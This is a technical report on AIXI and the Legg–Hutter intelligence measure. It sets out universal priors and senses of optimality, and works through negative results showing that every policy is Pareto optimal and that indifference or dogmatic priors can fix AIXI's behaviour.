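# Negative results about AIXI's optimality and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

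## Universal agents, universal priors and the ways an agent can be called optimal

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts with almost no knowledge of its environment, learns from experience, and acts to maximise its expected reward. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weights every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity, with sequential decision theory, which derives the best course of action from given probabilities. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it as an idealisation of learning and acting with unlimited computing power. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg used the same idea to define a measure of intelligence that gives any agent a score between 0 and 1.

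*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) described the theory as "parameter-free" and argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Several theorems from between 2010 and 2021 weakened these early claims. Nearly all of them depend on exactly what "optimal" means.

### The agent and its environment

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a number that a human supervisor enters. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

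A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, or the probabilities of its next action if the agent randomises. An *environment* $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward (together called a percept) for every history and action. The true environment, which the agent does not know, is written $\mu$. Both rules may depend on the whole history, whereas most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend only on the last observation and the current action. An environment here can contain things the agent cannot observe, or change its behaviour after a million steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds two restrictions that are standard in this theory, that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent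 has finitely many actions and percepts.

Hutter models the agent and its environment as separate Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer). They exchange symbols on shared tapes, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It fits a chess program well but a robot poorly, because the robot's computer is part of the world the robot acts on. Theorists call an agent that is part of the world it models an *embedded* agent.

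An endless sum of rewards may have no finite total, so a discount function gives the reward at step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$, and the weights add up to something finite. The normalizer $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$ is the weight that remains from step $t$ onward. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted future reward, divided by this normalizer:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

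The division keeps every value between 0 and 1, so an agent that gets reward 1 forever has value 1 at every step. $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy attains from that history. Without a history in brackets, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ means the value at the start.

The *effective horizon* $H_t(\varepsilon)$ measures how far ahead such an agent looks. It is the smallest number of steps $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon$, so the next $k$ steps hold all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. With geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, the horizon is the same at every age. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it is 29 steps if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 steps if $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$ and the same $\varepsilon$, it grows with age to roughly $19t$, or about 19,000 steps for an agent at step 1,000. The weights may also drop to zero after some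 step $m$, which gives the agent a finite lifetime.

### Short programs, large weights

The agent needs some opinion about environments before it has seen anything, and the theory takes that opinion from the length of programs. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, a machine that can simulate every other one. In effect this fixes a programming language, and $U$ is then the *reference machine*. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt:

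$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A sequence of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits. Similarly, the complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the complexity of its position in a list of all programs that compute environments. "Compute" is slightly loose here, because the class also contains environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, and environments that may stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the possibility of stopping mainly as a technical convenience, though one can read it as a chance that the agent dies.

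A *universal prior* $w$ gives every environment in this class a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. The standard choice is $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, so that each extra bit of program halves the weight. The *universal mixture* $\xi$ is the average of all the environments under these weights:

$$\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$$

Here $\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_{<t}$ if the agent takes the actions $a_{<t}$. Another way to get such a mixture is to take the probability that $U$ prints the percepts when it is given the agent's actions and a program chosen by coin flips. As percepts come in, Bayes' rule updates the weights to $w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})/\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$, so an environment that gave the observed percepts probability zero gets weight zero.

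A universal prior only has to give every environment a positive weight. A prior that puts 0.999 on one peculiar environment and spreads the remaining 0.001 over all the others is still universal.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

The choice of reference machine affects the complexity of a string by at most an additive constant. If $U'$ is another universal machine, then $U$ can run any program for $U'$ if we put an interpreter for $U'$ in front of it. Hence $K_U(x) \leq K_{U'}(x) + c$, where $c$ is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on $x$. This is the *invariance theorem*.

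In the passive case, where there are no actions, a universal mixture predicts a sequence generated by some program by always guessing the next symbol it holds most probable. It makes at most $K$ errors, where $K$ is the complexity of the true environment. The probability that the mixture gives to the sequence so far never falls below $2^{-K}$, because the true environment alone contributes that much. Each wrong guess at least halves this probability, since a symbol the mixture did not guess had probability at most 1/2. The probability starts no higher than 1, so it can halve at most $K$ times.

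If the sequence has a complexity of 100 bits on $U$ and an interpreter for $U$ takes 500 bits on $U'$, switching from $U$ to $U'$ raises the bound from 100 errors to 600, however long the sequence is. For random sequences, the bound limits how many more errors the predictor makes than one that knows the true probabilities. This bound grows with the square root of the number of errors the informed predictor makes, and it depends on the machine only through $K$.

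Leike points out that the constant can be huge. If the machine's shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, there is no guarantee about the first $m$ predictions. Prediction still succeeds in the limit, even with a badly chosen machine, partly because a predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right. An agent sees only what follows from the action it took, and Leike and Hutter proved that no such theorem can hold for agents.

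### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in a universal mixture:

$$\pi^{*}_{\xi} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

With a finite lifetime, one can in principle compute AIXI's choice by working backwards. For every history that could precede the last step, one picks the action with the highest expected reward under $\xi$. One then goes back a step, averages over the possible percepts, picks the best action given what will follow, and repeats this until reaching the present. Because $\xi$ is an average, so is the value in it: $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$. AIXI therefore explores when, under its current weights, the information it expects to gain is worth more than the reward it gives up.

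Strictly speaking, AIXI is a family of agents, because two actions can tie and, more importantly, there is a different $\xi$ for every reference machine. Hutter's description of AIXI as "parameter-free" is true only after someone has chosen the machine.

The *Legg–Hutter score* formalises an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. It averages a policy's value over all computable environments with universal-prior weights, and the average turns out to be the value in the mixture:

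$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)V^{\pi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

The score never reaches 0 or 1, because the class contains *heaven*, which gives reward 1 forever whatever the agent does, and *hell*, which gives reward 0 forever, both with positive weight. AIXI has the highest score by construction if it and the score use the same $\xi$.

### Senses of "optimal"

The most obvious standard of optimality is to match $V^{*}_{\mu}$ in the true environment from the first step. An agent that does not yet know which environment it is in cannot meet this standard, so the theory uses weaker ones.

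A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. It is *balanced Pareto optimal* if no other policy has a higher average value under a given prior, which is the same as having the highest Legg–Hutter score for that prior.

Two further standards concern the long run. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class, its shortfall from the best available value vanishes with probability 1:

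$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

A policy is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the running average of that shortfall goes to zero, so it may still do badly at times as long as those times become rare enough. In both cases, the history is the one the policy itself has produced. The shortfall is measured against the best that any policy could do from the agent's current situation, which may be much worse than what the agent could have achieved with better choices earlier.

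That gap appears when an environment contains a *trap*, a part the agent cannot leave once it has entered. An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Leike keeps the word for environments in which every policy eventually visits every state, and calls the looser condition "weakly communicating". From here on, this report uses "ergodic" in the looser sense, which is enough to exclude traps.

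### Two environments, worked by hand

Let the class hold just two environments, $\nu_1$ with weight 3/4 and $\nu_2$ with weight 1/4, and let there be two actions. In $\nu_1$ action $\alpha$ pays 0.6 and action $\beta$ pays 0.4. In $\nu_2$ action $\alpha$ pays 0 and action $\beta$ pays 1. Suppose to begin with that the first action settles everything, and the agent gets the same reward forever after. The scores are then

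$$\alpha:\ \tfrac34(0.6) + \tfrac14(0) = 0.45 \qquad\qquad \beta:\ \tfrac34(0.4) + \tfrac14(1) = 0.55$$

The Bayes-optimal choice is $\beta$, even though $\nu_1$ is three times as likely and $\alpha$ is the better action there. Both policies are Pareto optimal, since each does better than the other in one environment. Both are also strongly asymptotically optimal, because no choice after the first step makes any difference. Even an agent that took $\alpha$ in $\nu_2$, and so gets 0 forever, does as well from then on as any agent could from that position.

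Suppose the agent now chooses an action at every step, with geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the first step carries a tenth of the total weight. The first reward reveals which environment the agent is in, because each action gives different rewards in the two environments.

| Policy | Value in $\nu_1$ | Value in $\nu_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $\alpha$ | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.450 |
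| Always $\beta$ | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.550 |
| $\alpha$ once, then the better action | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| $\beta$ once, then the better action | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.685 |

The policy in the last row is Bayes-optimal, and this time the other standards also rule out some policies. "Always $\alpha$" is no longer Pareto optimal, because the learner that starts with $\alpha$ equals it in $\nu_1$ and beats it in $\nu_2$. The other learner dominates "always $\beta$" in the same way. Neither constant policy is asymptotically optimal, because "always $\beta$" trails by 0.2 forever if $\nu_1$ is the true environment, and "always $\alpha$" trails by 1 forever if $\nu_2$ is.

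Both learners pass both tests, and which one scores higher depends on the weights. If the weight of $\nu_1$ is above 5/6, the learner that starts with $\alpha$ scores higher; at 9/10 it leads by 0.630 to 0.622. In this toy class the scores differ by only about a hundredth of a point, and the weights were given. In the class of all computable environments, the weights come from a reference machine that someone must choose, and some environments contain traps, so the difference can be larger. The question is which of these kinds of optimality are still meaningful when no prior has been fixed.

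## The view that AIXI is optimal, and why Pareto optimality does not support it

Hutter openly claimed more for AIXI than he had proved. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he defined a universally optimal agent as one that starts without knowledge of its environment, and such that no other program solves or learns problems significantly faster. His main claim was that he expected AIXI to be such an agent. He added that he had trouble even stating the theorem he should try to prove, because the error bounds for prediction have no counterpart for agents.

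One of Hutter's examples shows why general error bounds are much weaker for agents than for predictors. Suppose one of 1,024 actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. These environments are simple, since about ten bits are enough to name the right action. But whatever order an agent tries the actions in, the right one comes last in some environment, and there the agent makes 1,023 mistakes. A predictor makes at most about ten mistakes on a sequence that takes ten bits to describe. As the complexity $K$ increases, the best general bound therefore grows like $2^K$ for agents and like $K$ for predictors. Hutter did not count this against AIXI because it is true of every agent.

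### The case for AIXI

The simplest argument is that AIXI is optimal by construction. Suppose a gambler faces several slot machines, each with an unknown probability of paying out. The usual Bayesian approach puts a uniform prior on each probability and maximises the expected winnings. Gittins found a practical way to compute the solution in 1979, and most people working on the problem regard that solution as optimal, although other approaches exist. AIXI takes the same Bayesian approach with a prior over all computable environments. No policy has a higher expected reward under this prior, so AIXI is optimal if one accepts the prior. The same argument works for an absurd prior, though, so it can only be as good as the reasons for choosing the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

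Hutter also looked for properties that do not mention the prior. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in any countable class of environments. Suppose some other policy did at least as well as the Bayes-optimal one in every environment and better in one. Every environment has a positive weight, so the other policy would have a higher average value. This is impossible, because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value by definition.

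He called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and went on to a stricter condition, balanced Pareto optimality, which limits how much a rival can gain in one environment by doing worse in another. If a rival does worse than the Bayes-optimal policy only in environment $\lambda$, by an amount $\Delta$, its gain in any other environment $\eta$ is at most $\Delta \cdot w(\lambda)/w(\eta)$. In the two-environment example above, the learner that starts with $\alpha$ does worse than the Bayes-optimal learner by 0.10 in $\nu_2$, so it can gain at most 0.033 in $\nu_1$. It gains 0.02.

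With the weights $2^{-K}$, this trade-off favours simple environments. If $\eta$ takes ten more bits to describe than $\lambda$, a sacrifice of 0.001 in $\lambda$ could in principle allow any gain in $\eta$, since $0.001 \times 1{,}024$ is more than 1, the largest possible gain. The same sacrifice in $\eta$ allows a gain of at most a millionth in $\lambda$.

Another result concerns what AIXI learns. Hutter's 2005 book contains a proof that the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges, in expectation, to the true value. Leike strengthened this to convergence with probability 1, for any policy and any prior that gives the true environment a positive weight:

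$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

The result needs no assumption about traps or Markov structure, but it covers only the policy that the agent follows. Suppose action $\beta$ always gives reward 0.5, and action $\alpha$ gives either 1 at every step or 0 at every step. The agent assigns the first possibility a weight of 1/20, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Trying $\alpha$ once and then keeping the better action has value $\tfrac{1}{20}(1) + \tfrac{19}{20}(0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.4775$, which is less than 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent always takes $\beta$. It correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 at every step, but if $\alpha$ gives 1, it misses half of the available reward.

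### Classes in which a Bayesian agent catches up

Hutter's most substantial positive result gives a condition under which the agent's behaviour, and not only its predictions, becomes as good as possible. He calls a policy *self-optimizing* in a class of environments if its value converges to the best available value in every environment of the class. Some classes have no such policy, but he proved that if a class has one, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is also self-optimizing.

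To see why, let $\sigma$ be a policy that does well in every environment of the class. Then

$$w(\mu)\big(V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\mu}\big) \;\leq\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\big(V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\nu}\big) \;\leq\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\big(V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\sigma}_{\nu}\big)$$

The first step holds because no shortfall is negative, so one term of the sum cannot exceed the whole. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value and so the lowest average shortfall. For example, if $\sigma$ comes within 0.001 of the optimum in every environment and the true environment has weight 1/50, then the Bayes-optimal policy comes within 0.05 of the optimum in the true environment. This bound goes to zero as the shortfall of $\sigma$ does.

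Hutter proved the theorem in two versions. One uses the average reward over a fixed lifetime, as the lifetime grows. The other uses the discounted value from the current step onward, with posterior weights that change as the agent learns. The second proof also requires that the posterior weight of the true environment $\mu$ does not tend to zero. This holds with probability 1 when $\mu$ generates the percepts, because the ratio $w(\mu)/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$ is positive and never rises on average, so it converges to a finite value.

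The main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter lets the agent act at random for the first $k_0$ steps, estimate the transition probabilities, and then follow the plan that is best under the estimate. The random phase loses a fraction of about $k_0/m$ of the reward, and the error from the estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k_0}$. With $k_0 = m^{2/3}$, both are of order $m^{-1/3}$. A lifetime of a million steps then has about 10,000 random steps and a shortfall of about 0.01, times a constant that depends on the environment. The Bayes-optimal agent does not use this method, but by the theorem its average reward also approaches the optimum.

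Under discounting, the result requires an effective horizon that grows without limit. The weights $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$ satisfy this, but geometric discounting does not. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon stays at about 300 steps, so 10,000 steps of exploration would take up nearly all of the total discount weight.

These results are mostly not about AIXI. Hutter lists bandits, classification, repeated games and prediction among the classes that allow self-optimizing policies, but in each case the agent uses a mixture over that class alone, so it knows from the start what kind of problem it faces. Leike writes that the theorem has been "a source of great confusion" because readers can easily mistake which history it concerns. If a policy that explores well produces the history, the Bayes-optimal policy does well from then on, but the theorem does not imply that the Bayes-optimal policy would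 have explored enough by itself. Hutter's application avoids this problem because his exploring agent ignores the history and starts afresh, so it satisfies the theorem's condition after any history.

### A first action that decides everything

The relevant class for AIXI is the class of all computable environments, and Hutter used a pair of environments to show that it has no self-optimizing policy. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. In environment $\mu_0$, taking action 0 first leads to heaven and taking action 1 first leads to hell. In $\mu_1$, the outcomes are swapped. Later actions have no effect in either environment.

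The best value is 1 in both environments. An agent that takes action 1 with probability $p$ has value $p$ in $\mu_1$ and $1-p$ in $\mu_0$. These values add up to 1, so the agent gets at most half of the optimum in at least one environment. A longer lifetime does not help, because the average reward does not depend on the number of steps. Both environments have very short programs, so they belong to every class that contains all computable environments, and no policy can be self-optimizing in such a class.

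This argument applies to the version of the theorem that averages reward from the start of the agent's life. It does not work for the discounted version, which counts only future reward, because from the second step on every policy is optimal in both environments. The discounted version's condition still fails in the class of all computable environments. If it held, AIXI would be asymptotically optimal there, and Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not.

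Hutter did not think the pair reflected badly on AIXI. He wrote that one should not blame an agent too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information, and that AIXI cannot be at fault for failing a task that no policy can solve. This defence is reasonable, but it does not show what AIXI has that other policies lack. Among the properties that do not depend on a prior, Pareto optimality was the one he had proved for the whole class of computable environments.

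### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In the heaven-or-hell pair, "take 0" and "take 1" are both Pareto optimal, because each earns more reward than the other in one of the two environments. Leike and Hutter use the same idea to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any supposedly better one, they construct an environment that treats both alike until their actions differ, and then rewards the original policy.

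Let $\pi$ be any policy, and suppose that another policy $\tilde\pi$ Pareto dominates it, meaning that $\tilde\pi$ has at least as high a value as $\pi$ in every environment of the class and a higher value in some environment $\rho$. Assume for now that both policies are deterministic.

If the two policies took the same action after every history that can arise in $\rho$, they would have the same value in $\rho$. So there is a history $h'$ that both policies can produce, after which they choose different actions and $\tilde\pi$ has the higher value in $\rho$. Let $h'$ be the shortest such history, taking the first alphabetically if there is a tie. Let $k$ be the step at which the policies diverge, so $h'$ has length $k-1$. Then $\Gamma_k > 0$, because if no reward from step $k$ onward counted, the values after $h'$ could not differ.

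Now define an environment $\mu$. For the first $k-1$ steps, it returns the percepts of $h'$, whatever the agent does. At step $k$, it checks whether the agent takes the action $\pi(h')$. If so, it pays 1 forever, and otherwise it pays 0 forever. (This assumes that rewards of 0 and 1 are among the possible percepts.)

In $\mu$ both policies see the same percepts and take the same actions up to step $k-1$, so they collect the same rewards. At step $k$ policy $\pi$ enters heaven and $\tilde\pi$ enters hell. The difference between their values is all the weight that remains:

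$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\mu} = \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1} > 0$$

So $\tilde\pi$ does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ belongs to the class, $\tilde\pi$ does not Pareto dominate $\pi$. This argument works for any policy $\pi$, so every policy is Pareto optimal.

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policies first differ at step 3, the first two steps have weights 0.10 and 0.09, and the remaining weight, 0.81, is the gap between the policies' values. If the first two rewards in $h'$ are 0.5 and 0.2, both policies collect 0.068 from them, so the values are 0.878 for $\pi$ and 0.068 for $\tilde\pi$. The gap is smaller if the policies first differ later, and at step 100 it is about 0.00003. Even that gap prevents $\tilde\pi$ from Pareto dominating $\pi$, because Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

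"Always $\alpha$" was not Pareto optimal in the class of two environments, but it is now. In that class it was dominated by the learner that starts with $\alpha$ and then takes the better action. After a first reward of 0, the learner switches to $\beta$, while "always $\alpha$" does not. One environment in the new class gives a reward of 0 at the first step, and from then on gives 1 forever if the second action is $\alpha$ and 0 forever if it is $\beta$. "Always $\alpha$" has value 0.9 there and the learner has value 0, so the learner no longer dominates it.

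Leike and Hutter call these protectors "buddy environments". There is one for every finite history and every action that could follow it, and all of them are in the class of computable environments. Leike later extended the proof to policies that randomise. The rival may then still take the favoured action, but less often than $\pi$, which shrinks the gap. If the first two steps are certain to produce $h'$, and $\pi$ then takes the favoured action with probability 0.7 and $\tilde\pi$ with probability 0.5, the gap falls from 0.81 to $0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.162$.

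### Why the protecting environment is in the class

The environment $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$, like AIXI, is not, because $\mu$ depends on $\pi$ only through the single action $\pi(h')$. A program for $\mu$ can store this action and the $k-1$ percepts of $h'$ as constants, so it never has to run $\pi$. We may be unable to find out which action AIXI would take after $h'$, and therefore which program computes $\mu$. But there is one candidate program for each of the finitely many actions, all of them compute environments in the class, and one of them computes $\mu$.

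The environment $\mu$ needs only $k + 2$ states: $k$ to count the steps up to the fork, one for heaven and one for hell. A fork at step 3 therefore takes five states. Leike and Hutter observe that $\mu$ is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the agent's observations may not reveal which of the finitely many states the process is in. Pareto optimality is therefore trivial in the class of all such processes too.

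Excluding traps does not change this. Suppose heaven and hell last for 20 steps, after which the environment returns to its starting state, so no mistake is permanent. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policies first differ at step 3, the 20 steps carry 0.71 of the total weight and all later steps carry 0.10. Even if $\tilde\pi$ got all of the later reward and $\pi$ got none, $\pi$ would still be ahead by 0.61. The same argument works with any discounting, provided heaven and hell last long enough.

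Restricting the class to prediction does not help either. Suppose the agent guesses the bits of an unknown computable sequence, gets reward 1 for each correct guess, and gives positive weight to every step. Take two deterministic predictors that first disagree at step $k$. Some computable sequence matches the first predictor's guesses from step $k$ for as long as we like and then consists of zeros. If it matches them for long enough, the weight of step $k$ exceeds everything the second predictor could gain afterwards, so the first predictor gets more total weighted reward. Every deterministic predictor is therefore Pareto optimal among predictors, including one that always guesses 0.

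### Where Pareto optimality still excludes something

Pareto optimality excludes a policy only if the class lacks environments that would favour it over other policies. In a class with a single environment, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the optimal ones. In the class of two environments, Pareto optimality excluded both constant policies because neither environment could change an action's reward after the first step.

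Some infinite classes have the same property. Take all environments with two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, in which each action always gives the same reward, some fraction from 0 to 1. Consider a policy that tries $\alpha$ first and, if the reward is 1, takes $\beta$ from then on. A policy that is otherwise identical but stays with $\alpha$ after a reward of 1 does at least as well in every environment, since no reward is higher than 1, and does better where $\alpha$ gives 1 and $\beta$ gives less. The first policy is therefore not Pareto optimal. To be Pareto optimal, it would need an environment where staying with $\alpha$ after a reward of 1 led to lower rewards than switching to $\beta$. This class has no such environment because the reward for $\alpha$ never changes.

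One can object that the protecting environments are contrived, and that a sensible policy should not be faulted for failing in a world built to punish it. This is a good reason to distrust Pareto optimality, which counts a strange environment that takes a million bits to describe as much as a simple one. To meet the objection, we have to either remove such environments from the class, which means assuming more about the world than that it is computable, or give them less weight, which means choosing a prior.

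AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments for every reference machine, as Hutter proved. But the policy that always takes the first action on its list and the policy that minimises expected reward under the mixture AIXI uses are also Pareto optimal in this class, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer AIXI to either of them.

This argument does not apply to balanced Pareto optimality, which weighs environments against each other. In the toy class, the learner that starts with $\alpha$ outscores "always $\alpha$" by 0.225. If we add the environment that protects "always $\alpha$" and scale down the other two weights to make room, the learner still scores higher when the new environment has less than a fifth of the total weight, and "always $\alpha$" scores higher when it has more. Every universal prior gives the protecting environment some weight, and the amount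 depends on the reference machine.

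## The view that AIXI is only as good as its prior

By definition, no policy has a higher value than AIXI in the universal mixture that AIXI uses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and adds that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. Anyone who doubts the prior therefore has little reason to think AIXI is a good agent. This matters more if changing the prior can greatly change what AIXI does.

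Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of prior can change AIXI's behaviour almost completely. They constructed a universal prior under which every policy is equally good and, for any computable policy, a universal prior under which it is best to keep following that policy. Both kinds of prior give every computable environment a positive weight, so agents that use them count as versions of AIXI. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" whose recommended behaviour depends on the choice of reference machine.

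### A prior under which every policy ties

The *indifference prior* is for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and let $U$ be an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter define a new machine $U'$, whose programs consist of $m$ arbitrary bits $s$ followed by a program $p$ for $U$:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\ a_{1:t}) = U(p,\ a_{1:t}\ \mathrm{xor}\ s_{1:t})$$

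The machine flips the agent's action at every step where $s$ has a 1, leaves all other actions unchanged, including those after step $m$, and runs $p$ on the result. If $s$ is all zeros, $U'$ runs $p$ exactly as $U$ would, so $U'$ is still universal.

For a given $p$, the programs made from the strings $s$ all have the same length, so they get the same weight. Suppose the agent acts for two steps and $p$ gives a reward of 1 whenever it receives action 1. The table shows the total reward for each pair of actions.

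| Actions | $s=00$ | $s=01$ | $s=10$ | $s=11$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Learning does not help the agent. If action 1 gives reward 1 at the first step, the agent can infer that the first bit of $s$ is 0. But the second step depends on the second bit, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

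The general proof works the same way. For any fixed sequence of actions, as $s$ runs through all strings of $m$ bits, the scrambled actions also run through all strings of $m$ bits, each exactly once. Summing over the programs of $U'$ therefore gives

$$\xi'(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = 2^{-m}\sum_{s}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,s)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the agent's actions. It is the probability that $\xi$ gives to the percepts if coin flips choose the actions. Every policy therefore has the same value in $\xi'$, the value of random behaviour in $\xi$. All policies are optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the same proof works if the machine shifts each action cyclically by a random amount instead of flipping it.

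This is the weaker of the two constructions. The machine, which has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, has to match the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than $m$ steps, its later actions have their ordinary effects and the policies no longer all tie.

### A prior that punishes any departure from one policy

The *dogmatic prior* works with any discounting. Let $\pi$ be a computable deterministic policy, such as "always take action $\alpha$", let $\xi$ be any universal mixture, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number.

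The first step is to define an environment $\nu$ that tests whether the agent is following $\pi$. As long as it is, $\nu$ gives every percept the same probability as $\xi$ does. If the agent departs from $\pi$, at step $k$ say, it gets a reward of 0 at that step and at every later step:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \begin{cases}\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) & \text{if the agent has followed } \pi \text{ so far}\\ \xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k}) & \text{if it first departed at step } k \text{ and } e_k,\ldots,e_t \text{ are all } (0,0)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

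Here $(0,0)$ is the percept with a blank observation and reward 0. A program for $\nu$ has to compute $\pi$'s action after every history, so $\pi$ must be computable. The buddy environments of the previous section depend on only one action of $\pi$, which a program can store.

Leike and Hutter then mix $\nu$ with the original mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, and the definition of a universal prior allows them to add up to less than 1. Every environment keeps at least a twentieth of the weight it had in $\xi$, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture.

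A simple machine has this prior. Take $\varepsilon = 1/16$. If a program starts with 0, the machine runs the rest on $U$, but switches to reward 0 forever as soon as the agent departs from $\pi$. If a program starts with 10000, the machine runs the rest on $U$ without interfering. The first kind of program has total weight 1/2 and the second has 1/32, as the formula requires.

Now suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ and seen some history $h$. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave this history the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the weight of $\nu$ is

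$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The probability of the history cancels, so the weight of $\nu$ does not depend on the history's length or contents. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight is $10/11$, or about 0.909, both at the start of the agent's life and after a million steps. The agent still learns, because the weights of the environments inside $\xi$ change as percepts come in, but the percepts never help it decide between $\xi$ and $\nu$.

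Let $v = V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ be the reward that the agent expects from $\pi$ from here on, and suppose that $v$ is more than 0.1.

| Next action | Value in $\nu$ (weight 0.909) | Value in $\xi$ (weight 0.091) | Value in $\xi'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $\pi$ | $v$ | $v$ | $v$, which is more than 0.1 |
| Depart from $\pi$ | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

In general, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. So whenever the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$, the action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one. The bound of 0.091 is generous, since it assumes that departing leads to a reward of 1 at every step unless $\nu$ is true.

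Suppose that in the true environment action $\alpha$ pays 0.2 at every step and action $\beta$ would pay 1, and let $\pi$ be "always take $\alpha$". The agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, so it comes to expect 0.2 from $\alpha$. It expects at most 0.091 from $\beta$, so it keeps taking $\alpha$ and gets a fifth of the reward it could have had.

If $\alpha$ gave a reward of only 0.05, the theorem would no longer apply, but the agent might still not switch. The part of the mixture without $\nu$ has a weight of 0.091, so it would have to predict a reward of more than 0.55 from $\beta$ for switching to look better than staying.

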